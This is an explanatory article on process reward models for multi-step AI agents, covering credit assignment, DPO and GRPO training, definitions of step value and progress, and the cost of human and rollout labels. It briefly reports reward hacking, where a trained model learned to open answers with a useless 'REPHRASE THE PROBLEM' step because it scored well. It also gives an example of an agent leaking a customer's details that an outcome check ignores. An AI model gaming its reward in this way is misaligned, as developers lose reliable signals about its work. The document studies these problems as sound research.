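# Process reward models for multi-step AI agents and the cost of supervising each step

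## Agents, trajectories and two places to put the reward

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's work. The usual alternative is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt, given at the end. PRMs came out of research on mathematical reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces their use at scale to a project in which human annotators judged every step of written solutions. Interest has since spread to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions in an environment, such as a website or a database, and reading the results.

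An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) noted in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* that most agent environments give feedback only at that point. A single score at the end contains little information about which actions helped.

### A shopping task, step by step

Suppose that a user asks an agent for waterproof walking shoes in blue, size 9, for less than 80 dollars. The agent works in a simulated online shop and takes five actions:

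1. It searches for "waterproof walking shoes".
2. It opens an item from the list of results.
3. It chooses the colour blue.
4. It chooses size 9.
5. It clicks "Buy".

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated shop with these kinds of action, and the example uses its rules. After each action the shop returns a new page, whose text is the agent's observation. A step, or turn, is one action and the observation that follows. *AgentCompass* (2026), a system for evaluating agents, counts steps in the same way, with each step made up of one model output, any tool call it contains and the environment's reply.

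The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, with the instruction, actions and observations in order. The observations don't include everything that affects the score. In WebShop, the scoring rule uses a list of each product's attributes. The agent never sees this list, so it has to work out from the product description whether, for example, a pair of shoes is waterproof.

The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in light of the trajectory so far. On the item page, the policy might give 60% to blue and 40% to black. (A language model writes its actions as text, one word fragment, or token, at a time, and often writes some reasoning first. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.)

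The agent receives the outcome reward when it clicks "Buy". In WebShop, this reward is the share of the user's conditions that the purchase meets, reduced if the product is the wrong type. The shoe request has four conditions: waterproof, blue, size 9 and under 80 dollars. An agent gets 1 for buying shoes that meet all four and 0.75 for buying the same shoes in black. Yao and colleagues count only a reward of 1 as success.

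A step reward, or process reward, is a score for a single step, such as the choice of blue. A PRM predicts this score from the trajectory up to that step. Developers can use the scores to train the policy or to choose between candidate actions while the agent runs.

### Value and advantage

A rollout is a continuation of the task from a given point to the end, sampled from a policy. From the item page, the agent might choose blue, then size 9, and buy in one rollout, and choose black in another. The value of a point is the expected outcome reward if a stated policy continues from there. Averaging the outcome rewards of several such rollouts gives a Monte Carlo estimate of this value.

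The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action at the same point. Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, writes this as A = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the situation s and Q(s, a) is the value after the agent takes action a in it.

Suppose only full success counts, and the policy picks blue 60% of the time, then picks the right size 90% of the time, and never goes back to correct a colour. The value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 before the colour choice, 0.9 after blue, and 0 after black. Choosing blue therefore has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, and choosing black has one of 0 − 0.54 = −0.54.

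These figures depend on the policy as well as the action. An agent that checked its selections before buying would often change black back to blue, so the same mistake would do much less harm.

### Why learning from one late reward is slow

Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome. Trajectories A and B are two attempts at the shoe task that differ in one step. A chooses blue and succeeds, while B chooses black and fails. The simplest rule when only the outcome is known gives +1 to every step of A and −1 to every step of B. The table compares these values with the advantages, under the further assumption that the policy always makes the same search and opens the same item.

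| Step | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Uniform credit (A / B) | Advantage (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Search | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | Open item | Open item | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | Choose blue | Choose black | +1 / −1 | +0.36 / −0.54 |
| 4 | Choose size 9 | Choose size 9 | +1 / −1 | +0.10 / 0 |
| 5 | Buy | Buy | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

The advantages correctly put most of the credit on the choice of colour. Uniform credit does no harm to the search or the opening of the item here, because both attempts have the same history up to that point and the +1 and −1 cancel. Size 9 was also right in both attempts, but in B the agent chose it with black shoes selected, so training with uniform credit makes the agent less likely to pick the right size in that situation.

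Real attempts rarely share their opening steps word for word. One may search for "waterproof walking shoes" and another for "blue rainproof trainers". If the first attempt fails because of the colour, its good query gets the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang describes the same problem in longer tasks. If an agent calls the wrong tool on its third turn and the attempt fails, uniform credit penalises the dozens of sound actions that follow as heavily as the mistake. Xiong and colleagues point to trajectories that succeed by accident after detours and errors, in which uniform credit rewards every detour.

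The outcome reward is still valid, because over enough attempts good queries appear in successes more often than in failures, and the undeserved credit averages out. But this can take many attempts, particularly when a trajectory has many steps and only a few of them matter. There is no simple formula for how the noise grows with trajectory length. According to Zhang, the noise also depends on the baseline against which training compares each reward, and on how the trajectories vary.

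### Two ways to train the policy: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs. A preference pair is a better and a worse action from the same point, such as blue and black on the item page. Training makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RRO*, apply it to the actions of agents with this loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

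loss = −log σ( β log [π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)] − β log [π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)] )

a⁺ is the better action, a⁻ is the worse one, π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the reference model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the probability of blue from 60% to 80% and lowers that of black from 40% to 20%, with β at 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.48.

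*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, stresses that it needs no reinforcement learning. It also needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a formula links the reward to the probabilities that the best policy and the reference model give to the same output, so training can fit the policy to the preferences directly. Developers can also collect the preference pairs in advance, which Xiong and colleagues preferred to online reinforcement learning because they considered the latter unstable for agents.

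DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two actions, so it can fall even as the better action becomes less likely, provided that the worse one's probability drops faster. Xiong and colleagues consider this a particular risk in agent tasks, where few actions are correct and many are wrong, and they add a second loss that directly raises the probability of successful trajectories. A pair may also consist of two whole trajectories, one successful and one failed. The credit problem then returns, because everything B did after choosing black counts as worse, including choosing the right size.

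Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from fresh attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The policy attempts the same task several times, each trajectory gets an outcome reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

credit = (reward of the trajectory − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the shoe task and two succeed. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The formula then gives each success about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every action in the successful trajectories and lowers the probability of every action in the failed ones, with a limit on how far each update can move the policy. For a group of one success and one failure, the formula gives the +1 and −1 in the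 table above.

GRPO is attractive because it uses the group average as its baseline and so needs no second model to estimate values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, notes that for the same reason developers often run GRPO with far more samples per task than they use with older methods.

The GRPO literature calls the resulting number an advantage, which can mislead because the number compares a whole trajectory with the others in its group, and every step receives the same value. *VeriGate* (2026) describes GRPO as having "no explicit mechanism for step-level credit assignment". GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, because every credit is then zero. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about groups of failures, which give no signal at any step however close some of the attempts came.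 A graded reward such as WebShop's reduces the problem because it still separates a purchase worth 0.75 from one worth 0.25.

### Test environments and the length of trajectories

Four test environments recur in research on step rewards for agents:

- **WebShop** is the simulated shop described above, with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers.
- **ALFWorld**, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, offers a text version of a simulated home, where the agent carries out six types of household task (heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table, for example) and earns a reward only for completing the whole task.
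- **InterCode-SQL**, one of the environments that Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, built, gives the agent a question and a database, lets it run queries and read the results, and scores how closely its last output matches the correct records.
- **τ²-bench**, from Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, casts the agent as a customer-service representative who must help a simulated user, and in its telecom tasks that user can also act on the shared environment with tools.

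According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success on the retail and airline tasks in τ²-bench depends on whether the agent told the user everything essential and whether the database is in the correct state after the conversation.

How much a late reward matters depends on how many steps come before it. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Setting | Turns | Points of decision | Tokens |
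|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 3–10 reasoning steps | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 20–100 reasoning steps | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5–20 turns | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 20–100 or more turns | 100,000–500,000 or more |

In mathematics, a "step" is a passage of reasoning within a single reply, and the model receives no observation from an environment between steps. A long competition solution can still have as many steps as a software task.

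Trajectory lengths vary widely within each setting. In WebShop, human experts visited 11.3 pages per task on average, with a range of 4 to 114, while the agent trained by Yao and colleagues averaged 4.5. On InterCode-SQL, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 took between 4.3 and 7.3 turns on average, depending on the prompting method. In ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues stopped training episodes after 50 steps, and the expert demonstrations Xiong and colleagues collected there took at most 20 turns.

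Software tasks generally take more turns, and the number depends heavily on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) measured a median of 39 to 42 turns on SWE-bench for the 30B version of Nemotron-3, and 70 to 74 for the 550B version. In *SWE-Master* (2026), most of the solved tasks took between 20 and 60 turns, and the share of tasks solved fell as the number of turns rose. Some coding tasks are much shorter. *AgentCompass* reports about four steps for SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. At the other extreme, *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) records a coding session in which the user sent 27 messages and the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

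## What a step reward measures: correctness, chance of success or progress

Researchers use the term "process reward" for three different measurements. Correctness is whether a step is right in itself. Value is the chance that the task succeeds if a stated policy continues from that point. Progress is how much the step changed that chance. The same action can score well on one measure and badly on another, so a PRM's scores are hard to interpret without knowing which measure the PRM predicts. The terminology often doesn't make this clear, and *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors use "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably.

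### Three formulas and one example

As before, s is the situation before the step and a is the action. The policy π takes all later actions, and the outcome reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

correctness: c(s, a) = 1 if the step is right, 0 if it is wrong

value: Q_π(s, a) = average outcome reward if the agent takes a and π then continues

progress: A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

Progress is the advantage under another name, with V_π(s) as the value before the step.

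Suppose an agent in the simulated shop is viewing a page of search results and has a 0.5 chance of buying the right shoes. Action A, a new search that adds the colour, raises that chance to 0.8. Action B, opening the first result, lowers it to 0.4. The policy takes action A a quarter of the time and action B the rest of the time.

| Action | How often the policy takes it | Correctness | Value | Progress |
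|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: search again with the colour | 25% | 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| B: open the first result | 75% | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Neither action is a mistake, so both count as correct. The average value over the two actions is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as before the step. This always holds, because the value before a step is defined as the average over the policy's possible next actions. Advantages therefore average to zero. They also shift as the policy learns. Once the policy takes A three quarters of the time, the value before the step rises to 0.7, and the advantages become +0.1 for A and −0.3 for B, even though each action's chance of success is unchanged.

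At any one point, value and progress rank the actions in the same order, because progress is value minus a constant. They can rank steps taken from different points differently. Suppose a second attempt has a 0.9 chance of success and takes a step that lowers it to 0.85. By value, this step ranks above action A, even though it lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and A raised it by 0.3.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) and *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) both calculate progress as the difference between the values after two successive steps. This shortcut assumes that an action always gets the same reply from the environment. When replies vary, as they do with a simulated customer, the difference also reflects luck. The same question scores higher if the customer happens to give a helpful answer than if the answer is unhelpful.

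Value and correctness are also easy to confuse when labels come from rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common labeling rules. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats a hard label of 1 as meaning the step is correct. But with eight rollouts, an action with a 10% chance of success has a 57% chance of getting that label (1 − 0.9⁸).

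In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of label affects what a PRM is good at. They tested PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels scored 40.1 out of 100, while one trained on 264,000 solutions with human correctness labels scored 56.5. The rollout-trained PRM did slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions, with 65.9% of its chosen answers correct against 64.9% for the other, though taking the most common answer did better than either (66.2%). The much larger gap in finding errors is consistent with the definitions, since rollout labels train a PRM to predict success.

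### Cases where the measures disagree

The table applies the three measures to harder cases, with invented chances of success.

| Action | Correct? | Chance of success, before and after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a promising listing that turns out not to come in size 9 | Yes | 0.5, 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chooses black instead of blue, but usually checks before buying | No | 0.9, 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Asks a customer which of two orders to cancel | Yes | 0.6, 0.9 | +0.3 |
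| Cancels the wrong order for good | No | 0.6, 0 | −0.6 |
| Emails a customer's details to a stranger, which the final check ignores | No | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |
| Looks up the wrong person, but knows the answer from memory | No | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |

Opening the promising listing led to a dead end, but a correctness label still marks the step as correct because the agent chose well on the information it had. Value is more useful for deciding what to do next, since a 0.2 chance of success is a good reason to go back and try another listing. The negative progress seems unfair to the agent, but over many tasks most promising listings will come in the right size, and the average credit for opening them will reflect that.

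A progress reward works best for an error that the agent later repairs. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately uses the back button. They argue that agent actions therefore have no clear-cut correctness. A progress reward gives a small penalty for the mistake and a matching credit for the repair.

Correctness labels from mathematics fit this case badly because they often stop at the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define their labels this way in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, on the grounds that correctness can become ambiguous after that error. Under this rule, an agent's repair would get no label. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapted the labels to agents that use tools in *AgentProcessBench*. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or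 harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake, and the correction gets +1. Two annotators using these rules agreed on 89.1% of the steps, so correctness is less elusive for agents than Xi and colleagues suggest.

The question about the two orders changes nothing in the shop's database, but it improves the agent's chance of success. In the table's example, the policy asks a third of the time, which gives it a 0.9 chance of success, and otherwise guesses, which gives it a 0.45 chance. The value before the step is therefore ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.45 = 0.6, and asking makes progress of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. This gain depends on the policy using the answer. If the agent asks the same question again, the value stays at 0.9 and progress is zero. Progress is the better measure here because value alone would make the repeated question look useful.

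A score based on visible closeness to the goal would also undervalue steps that gather information or prepare for later ones. In another example from Xi and colleagues, an agent has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. They use the example to argue for adding progress to value, but an accurate value would already credit the detour because the agent can't post without logging in.

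A plain right-or-wrong label doesn't distinguish a minor mistake from an irreversible one. Choosing the wrong colour and cancelling the wrong order are both incorrect, but the first lowers the agent's score by 0.1 and the second lowers it to zero. Value and progress capture this difference as long as the outcome reward covers the damage. If the final check covers only the order, an email to a stranger leaves the chance of success unchanged, and only a correctness label with a rule against such harm would penalise it. Fan and colleagues list mistaken emails and deleted files among the irreversible effects of tool use, and their −1 label covers harmful steps and breaches of policy.

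### Right answers after faulty searches

Judging steps by correctness also makes the most sense when an agent reaches the right answer by luck. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times per question. In one example, a baseline model confused Vernon Sewell with John Sewell and gave a wrong answer. If the answer had been the same for both men, the faulty search would have led to a right answer, and an outcome reward would have reinforced it. Estimating the chance of success from more rollouts would reveal the problem only if the success was a fluke. When the model can reliably produce the answer from its training, its chance of success stays high however bad the search was.

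Kim and colleagues judge each step on its logic and its evidence. A language model, QwQ-32B, labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad using a written rubric. Under this rubric, a claim that the retrieved documents do not support is bad even if it is true, and a meaningfully different search after a failed one is good. Kim and colleagues also kept the steps that follow an error, because an agent can recover by searching again.

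They trained a PRM on these labels and used it to build preference pairs for DPO. For each question, the policy explored a tree of alternative steps. Each step's score combined the quality of the final answers it led to with 0.3 times the PRM's rating of the step (1 for good, 0 for bad). The score thus mixes value and correctness. Because the PRM's rating had a low weight, it could decide between steps with similar outcomes but not outweigh large differences in outcome.

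For comparison, Kim and colleagues built pairs from the same trees using outcomes alone. Of the correct answers from the model trained on those pairs, 40.3% came after at least one flawed step. Adding the PRM's verdicts cut this share to 26.8% and raised the average exact-match rate across five question sets from 32.7% to 34.5%.

The fall in flawed steps is partly to be expected, because QwQ-32B measured it with the same rubric it had used to label the PRM's training data. The gain in accuracy does not have this problem, but it is small and depends on the weight given to the PRM's verdict. Accuracy was 31.4% with a weight of 0.5, lower than without the PRM, and 33.4% with a weight of 1. This uneven pattern suggests that differences of this size are partly due to chance.

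Checking a trajectory's logic without checking its evidence did not work in this setting. Kim and colleagues also used two existing PRMs, one for mathematics and one for several subjects, to choose among up to 128 candidate trajectories per question. The quality of the chosen answers fell as the number of candidates grew, because the PRMs often gave high scores to trajectories with plausible but unsupported claims.

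Agents often take flawed steps on the way to success in other tasks too. In the successful trajectories that Fan and colleagues collected, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were incorrect, depending on the benchmark.

### Why value depends on who continues

A weak model may fail after a good step, and a strong model may correct a bad step and still succeed.

Ding and colleagues measured both effects in mathematics. They took solutions from ProcessBench in which human annotators had marked the first error, and had four small models run eight rollouts from every step. They compared the human label with the first step from which no rollout succeeded. Models that placed the error too early mostly did so on questions they rarely solved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good at correcting mistakes, tended to place the error too late on questions it usually solved, while a Llama model did so about equally on easy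 and hard questions.

Their remedy divides the model's success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole question, and caps the result at 1. Suppose a strong model solves a question 80% of the time from the start and 60% of the time after a certain step, while a weak model manages 40% and 30%. Both models then give the step a score of 0.75. This score measures progress from the start of the task, as a ratio. It is independent of the model only if a stronger model multiplies every chance of success by the same factor. A model that is unusually good at repairing one kind of mistake would still score that mistake too highly.

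No single policy is right for estimating the value of a step. When choosing a particular agent's next action, the relevant value is that agent's own chance of success after taking it. With labels from an older or stronger model, a path that the current agent cannot finish may score highly.

### Measuring progress with a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues proposed training one model, the base policy, but measuring progress by the success rate of a different model chosen for that purpose, which they call the prover.

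They argue that a step reward should help the policy find correct final answers. They doubt that correctness is the best guide, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. They also reject the prover's raw value as a reward. When they tried adding it, the trained model began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This useless step earned a high value because a capable prover could still solve the problem after it, but it would have scored about zero for progress.

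Training on outcomes, averaged over many attempts, already changes the probability of each action according to its advantage under the current policy. Adding the same advantage as a step reward makes the average update larger without changing its direction, which is the argument for using a separate prover. With only a few attempts, however, accurate advantages could still reduce the noise from giving every step the same credit.

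The step reward that Setlur and colleagues propose is

reward = Q_π(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a)

where π is the base policy, μ is the prover, and α sets the weight of the prover's progress.

The prover's chance of success must depend on which action the base policy takes. A very weak prover almost always fails and a very strong one almost always succeeds, whatever the action, so progress is close to zero in both cases. Setlur and colleagues suggest a "best-of-K" policy, which makes K attempts from the same point and keeps a successful one if there is any. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table uses this formula to show the difference in value between two actions, first in the shop example and then in a much harder task.

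| K | Actions with values 0.8 and 0.4 | Actions with values 0.08 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy itself) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On the easier task, every increase in K makes the actions harder to tell apart. On the hard task, a moderately stronger prover separates them better, until it too succeeds from almost anywhere. (A hard label from eight rollouts follows the same formula, so on average it measures the value for a best-of-8 policy.)

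Setlur and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the base policy, assuming exact values and a small update. The bound rises when the prover's advantages differ more between the base policy's actions. It falls when the prover and the base policy rank those actions in opposite orders. Neither condition requires the prover to be stronger than the base policy.

The experiments date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. They used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Step-by-step search with the new rewards was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with a model that predicts the outcome, and it used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. In reinforcement learning, the new rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone and needed five to six times fewer training samples.

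Weaker provers helped stronger models in these tests. For search with the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model. In reinforcement learning, the 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B policies.

These results come from short mathematical solutions, limited to 512 tokens in the reinforcement learning runs, and do not show that the method works for long agent tasks. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline for mathematical reasoning. Setlur and colleagues left open how to find a good prover as the base policy improves. In their training runs, the policy soon became stronger than the fixed prover, but the gains continued. Xi and colleagues later combined value and progress in a PRM for agents, but they measured both under the agent's own policy, without a separate prover.

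## What a step label costs

A PRM learns from scored steps. Outcomes are easy to score when a program can check them, as WebShop's scoring rule does. Programs can rarely check single steps, so developers must either pay people to judge them or use computing time on rollouts. Researchers tried both methods in mathematics, and both cost far more for an agent's steps.

### Labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 human step labels. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labels therefore mixed correctness with progress, although the PRM picked solutions best when the researchers counted neutral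 steps as positive.

The labellers could see the right final answer, but no worked solution that might bias them towards one method. Before starting, each had to match the researchers' judgement on at least 75% of 30 test problems. Each later round of work included 10 to 20 test problems, and the researchers dropped labellers whose quality slipped too far. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About a quarter of the labels were for quality control or came from unfinished tasks, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution.

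At first, labellers judged several alternatives for each step and wrote their own if all were bad. Preference pairs need this kind of data, but it was slow to collect. The alternatives were often repetitive, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Only about 5% of the final labels come from this phase. Afterwards, labellers received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

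The researchers also chose which solutions to show labelers. Labeling a solution with an obvious mistake does little to improve a PRM, so they picked solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Barring grading errors, the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection, known as active learning, makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. Human labels were too expensive for a direct test, so the estimate comes from a simulation in which the large PRM supplied the labels for training smaller PRMs. The figure applies to selection with a fixed model, because retraining the model used for selection between rounds made the simulation unstable and did not improve results.

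To compare step labels with outcome labels, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of many solutions for each of 500 held-out problems. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model (PRM) picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

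The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, and the outcome model on about ten times as many. A smaller experiment removed this difference by training models on the same solutions with different labels. At every training set size, step labels from the large PRM produced better models than outcome labels did, whether the outcome labels came from checking the final answer or from the same PRM, which could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

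This is good evidence that a step label contains more information than an outcome label. It doesn't show which is better value for money, because the experiment compared equal numbers of solutions rather than equal costs, and a program can grade MATH answers for almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues interpret their results as showing that a little step supervision and a lot of outcome supervision lead to similar performance.

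Labelling an agent's steps takes longer than labelling lines of algebra because the labeller has to read the web pages or database records that the agent saw. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls human step labels for agents prohibitively expensive. Fan and colleagues collected human labels for agents as a benchmark, which needs far fewer labels than a training set.

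### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with rollouts. For each step of a solution, a second model, the "completer", finishes the problem several times from that point. A program checks the final answers, and the results determine the step's soft or hard label, as described earlier. People supply only the correct answer to each problem.

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with eight rollouts per step. If the average solution had only five steps, this took 17.6 million rollouts. They acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computing power but consider it much cheaper than human labelling.

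To check the labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels agreed with the human ones. More rollouts brought the soft labels closer to the human ones but made the hard labels worse, because a completer given enough attempts will sometimes succeed after a bad step. However, the choice between hard and soft labels made little difference to the finished PRM.

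A more recent check found a similar error rate in a different task. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses rollouts to label the reasoning of a model that writes software tests. Reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or 10.2%. They could see the automatic labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Reinforcement learning with the rollout-trained PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with the PRM and to 81.8% with the outcome model. These models are now very old, but the labelling method is still the standard baseline for methods that need less compute.

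In one comparison on MATH, a PRM trained on the automatic labels outperformed one trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this was because their dataset was four times as large and its solutions came from models like the ones being tested, whereas those in PRM800K came from GPT-4. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether one automatic label is as good as one human label.

### The bill for an agent

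When applied to an agent, the same method restarts the task from each step. Suppose a trajectory has T steps, and at each step the developers consider K candidate actions and run m rollouts for each. Suppose also that they can save the environment's state before every step and restore it at will.

A rollout from step 1 takes T actions, counting the candidate itself. A rollout from step 2 takes T − 1 actions, and so on down to a single action at the last step. Added together, one rollout from every step takes

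T + (T − 1) + … + 1 = T(T + 1)/2 actions.

With K candidates and m rollouts for each, the total is

cost with saved states = K · m · T(T + 1)/2.

Without saved states, every rollout has to start at the beginning and repeat the earlier actions before trying the candidate. Each of the K · m · T rollouts then takes T actions:

cost with replay = K · m · T².

The table gives the number of actions for five candidates and five rollouts each.

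| Steps in the trajectory | One plain attempt | Labelling from saved states | Labelling with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,375 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 31,875 | 62,500 |

The compute needed to label a trajectory grows roughly with the square of its length. A trajectory five times as long takes about 23 times as much compute, because there are more points to restart from and the rollouts are longer on average. The developers could use the compute for labelling one 50-step trajectory from saved states to run 637 plain attempts instead, each with its own outcome reward.

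Saved states roughly halve the number of actions in long tasks. They reduce the model's workload by less, because the replayed actions are already recorded and the model doesn't have to generate them again. Replay mostly adds time spent waiting for the environment.

Trying only the action that the agent took (K = 1) cuts the number of actions to a fifth, or 6,375 for 50 steps. Wang, Li and colleagues label steps in mathematics solutions this way. The method gives every step a value, and the difference between successive values estimates progress. Developers still don't learn whether another action would have been better.

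The formula treats all rollouts as equally long, but a real agent may finish early after a good step or continue to the step limit after a bad one. The formula still gives a fair idea of the scale. Zhang cites one set-up for SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. At the same number of tokens per turn, labelling one such trajectory with K = m = 5 would take about 106 million tokens. Labelling a ten-step school mathematics solution of 800 tokens would take 110,000, about a thousandth as many.

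### How many rollouts one comparison needs

Five rollouts per candidate are too few to compare similar actions. If an action's true chance of success is p, the average of m rollouts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/m).

At p = 0.5 and m = 5, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/m) is 0.22, so an estimate will often be off by 0.2 or more. Comparing two actions combines the errors of both estimates, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or √(2p(1 − p)/m).

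Suppose that two actions have chances of success of 0.55 and 0.45, and that each chance is estimated from m rollouts. The gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors when the standard error of the difference is 0.05. The variance of the difference is about 2 × 0.25/m, and setting this equal to 0.05² gives m = 200. With 200 rollouts each, the better action scores higher about 98% of the time. With five each, it scores higher only 50% of the time, the two tie 23% of the time, and the worse action scores higher 26% of the time.

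The number of rollouts is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of rollouts. The next table shows the cost of labelling one trajectory from saved states, assuming five candidates per step and chances of success near 0.5.

| Gap between two actions | Rollouts per action | Actions for 10 steps | Actions for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 13,750 | 318,750 |
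| 0.1 | 200 | 55,000 | 1,275,000 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 220,000 | 5,100,000 |

The noise is lower when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Around p = 0.9, about 72 rollouts are enough to detect a gap of 0.1. But the steps that most need a label tend to be those where success and failure are about equally likely.

A PRM can still learn from individual labels that are much noisier than this. Training averages over many similar steps, and the errors partly cancel if labels are as likely to be too high as too low. This helps explain why eight rollouts per step worked in mathematics. Preference pairs are more vulnerable to noise. If developers run five rollouts for each of two actions and treat the higher-scoring action as better, many pairs will rank the worse action higher, and training will need a large number of pairs to overcome this.

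Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, studied this noise in mathematics. They proved that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the plain average of the rollouts has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate that uses only those rollouts. A better estimate therefore needs information beyond the rollouts.

ComMCS takes a second estimate of the current step's value from the next step, which already has rollouts of its own. A state's value equals the average value of the states that may follow it, so the next step's estimate is also an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the current value. ComMCS combines the two estimates with weights that add up to 1.

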